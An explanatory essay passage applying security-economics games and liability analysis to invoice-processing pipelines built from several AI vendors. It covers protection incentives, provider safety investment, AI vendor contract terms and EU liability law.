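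When parties can self-insure, one party's weak protection can lead all of them to stop protecting. If the least protected party has a protection level of 0.8, matching it costs each party 1.6 and leaves an expected loss of 2. The total of 3.6 is cheaper than self-insurance. At a level of 0.7, the total rises to 4.4, so everyone self-insures and stops protecting. The switch happens when the lowest level falls below (pL − c)/(pL − b), which is 0.75 here. It becomes more likely as the number of parties grows. If each party has an independent 5% chance of dropping its protection, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three parties and 40% with ten.

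In the best-shot case, one party protecting fully while the others do nothing is an equilibrium when b is less than both c and pL. The protecting party would pay more if it stopped, and the others already pay nothing. Grossklags and colleagues conclude instead that no equilibrium includes protection, because the parties keep switching between protecting and free riding. Their argument still helps explain why the parties may struggle to agree on who should protect.

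They also introduce a weakest-target game, in which an attack harms only the least protected parties and always succeeds against them. Each party wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected one, so no fixed set of protection levels is stable. In the equilibrium they calculate, the parties choose at random, and each self-insures with probability 1 − (c/pL)^(1/(N−1)), which is 37% for three parties and 10% for ten.

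This competition wastes money because it mostly moves the attack from one party to another. In equilibrium each party's expected cost is 4, or 12 for all three. The group's total would be only slightly more than 4 if one party self-insured and went without protection while the other two bought just enough protection to be less attractive targets. The group could also set up a decoy system to attract the attacker. In a second version, protection can stop the attack itself. With these figures, full protection by everyone is then an equilibrium. It costs the three parties 6 in total, which is still more than the decoy would cost.

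A company loses money whichever stage of its invoice pipeline a fraudster deceives, so the weakest-target game doesn't fit the stages of one pipeline. It fits several companies with separate pipelines better. If fraudsters look for the company with the worst reader, a better reader partly protects its owner by sending the fraud to other companies.

### Applying the rules to a pipeline from several vendors

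Nobody has tested these models on pipelines of language models, so what follows is inference. A chain of stages resembles the weakest-link case because effort on one stage can't replace missing effort on another, but the incentives can be worse. Suppose the company's stages and the vendor's stage each work with probability 1 − exp(−x), independently, and both have to work. With the same values and costs as before, the optimum gives a success rate of 0.77, but in the only equilibrium neither party makes any effort. Each party's work is worth less when the other's part of the pipeline often fails, so when one cuts back, the other does too. Real language models work fairly well before anyone improves them, so the actual result would be less extreme.

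One party should be responsible for a filter that serves the whole pipeline, preferably the party that can build it most cheaply. Each vendor should have to meet a separate standard for hardening its own stage. Full compensation from a single vendor would be a poor substitute, because the company would then have little reason to maintain its list of approved accounts.

A due-care standard works only if someone can check whether a vendor met it. A vendor's effort is hard to observe, but the company can test the results. The contract could set a maximum attack success rate on an agreed test, a minimum accuracy on sample invoices, and a notice period for model changes. It should also require each vendor to log its stage's inputs and outputs. The company should negotiate first with the vendor that has the least to gain from a reliable pipeline, because the others have little reason to exceed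 that vendor's standard.

### Model providers and the firms that build on them

A vendor's reader probably runs on a model from a third company, which the invoice company may never deal with. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents cost only the firms money, but the provider has a reason to prevent them because firms will pay more for a safer model.

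The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. When the provider does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls. Competition generally leads the firms to train more than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may do too little because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose the provider charges subscriptions and receives half of the gain from each agreement. Suppose also that the firms do some training, and that the provider has to quadruple its training to double the benefit to a firm. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider would then do only a quarter of the training that is best for the industry.

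Safety rules that apply to only one party can make the final system less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that brings a model to safety level β₀ and a specialist that raises it to β₁. In its simplest example, revenue equals β₁, the developer's cost is β₀² and the specialist's is (β₁ − β₀)². If they split the revenue equally without regulation, each adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.50.

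Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.40. The developer can then do nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement, which raises the developer's profit from 0.1875 to 0.20 but lowers final safety to 0.40. With these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. But if the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the specialist, safety is double its unregulated level and each party's profit rises to 0.25. Both parties would prefer to agree to these levels without a regulator, but once the developer had finished, the specialist would gain by doing less.

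Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model having simpler costs, no competition and no detailed bargaining. It probably also matters when the parties agree on payment. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after choosing its safety training, so doing less lowers the fee, whereas Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue shares beforehand. Both models are theoretical, and Tsoy's excludes catastrophic accidents. They suggest that a company buying a pipeline should set requirements for the underlying model as well as the vendor's finished stage, and should see the test results before agreeing on a price.

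### What current contracts say

Standard contracts mostly leave the risk with the customer. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. The providers consistently gave users rights to the output and made them responsible for checking it. Anthropic's consumer terms limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid. Replit and Cursor required users to cover some of the provider's losses. Large business customers may be able to negotiate better terms than these published ones.

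OpenAI's terms offered some business customers protection against claims over the model's output, but not if they had disabled or ignored safety features. This in effect holds the customer to a standard of due care. Contracts less often hold the vendor to one. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports data from the contract-rating company TermScout. In its sample, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, and 38% capped the customer's. Only 17% of the contracts guaranteed that the product would work as documented, compared with 42% for online software in general.

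According to Common Paper, which sells contract software, 96% of contracts for online software cap liability at the fees paid. If the reader's vendor charges $6,000 a year, it would owe at most $6,000 for an $88,000 fraudulent payment, or about 7% of the loss. As the negligence example showed, a vendor with capped liability can still have an incentive to invest if it has a clear standard to meet, but without one it has much less reason to do so.

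A promise to pay is also worth little if the vendor can't afford to keep it. The law firm Honigman reports that insurers increasingly limited or excluded coverage for AI-related losses in 2025 and 2026. The company should ask what insurance each vendor has, and rely more on measures such as delayed payments if the coverage is inadequate.

### What the law adds

European rules assign duties to several parties in the chain but do little for a business that loses money. The EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents*, a March 2026 paper, notes that a model provider can't foresee every risk of using its model in a particular agent. If a downstream firm changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, that firm becomes its legal provider, and the original provider has to cooperate. An assistant that only pays suppliers' invoices probably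 isn't high-risk under the Act.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. But the directive covers harm to people, not to companies, and *Agents IA* says it excludes lost money, so the invoice company couldn't use it to recover a fraudulent payment.

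The bank may also refuse to bear the loss. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reported that the bank was also blocking outside agents from customer accounts.

Legislators haven't settled how to fill these gaps. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discussed what the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive left unresolved, including how to assign responsibility along the chain. Later that month, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a split in the European Parliament over reviving such rules.

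*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes holding each party liable for failures in the layer it controls, even if a contract names someone else as the system's owner. This resembles a separate standard for each stage, but failures between stages would still be hard to assign. If the reader leaves out the word "reminder" and nobody specified that it should copy that word, the vendor and the company can each blame the other. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which engineers took responsibility only for the parts they directly controlled. The contract should therefore specify what each stage must pass on and who checks it.

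Proving who caused a loss is also hard. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the separation and redundancy that would make failures easy to isolate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that users understand their own purpose best but may not know of weaknesses the developer has found. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, under which each contributor pays its share unless it can show otherwise. Such a rule would give every vendor a reason to keep good records.

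*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law to AI agents. If several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in reducing it. The person who approves the last step may be liable while the designer of the memory or retrieval layer that caused the error is not. In the invoice pipeline, the employee who approved a payment could be blamed for a mistake in the vendor's reader. No jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided how to divide this liability, so the company's contracts will largely determine how much each vendor stands to lose.
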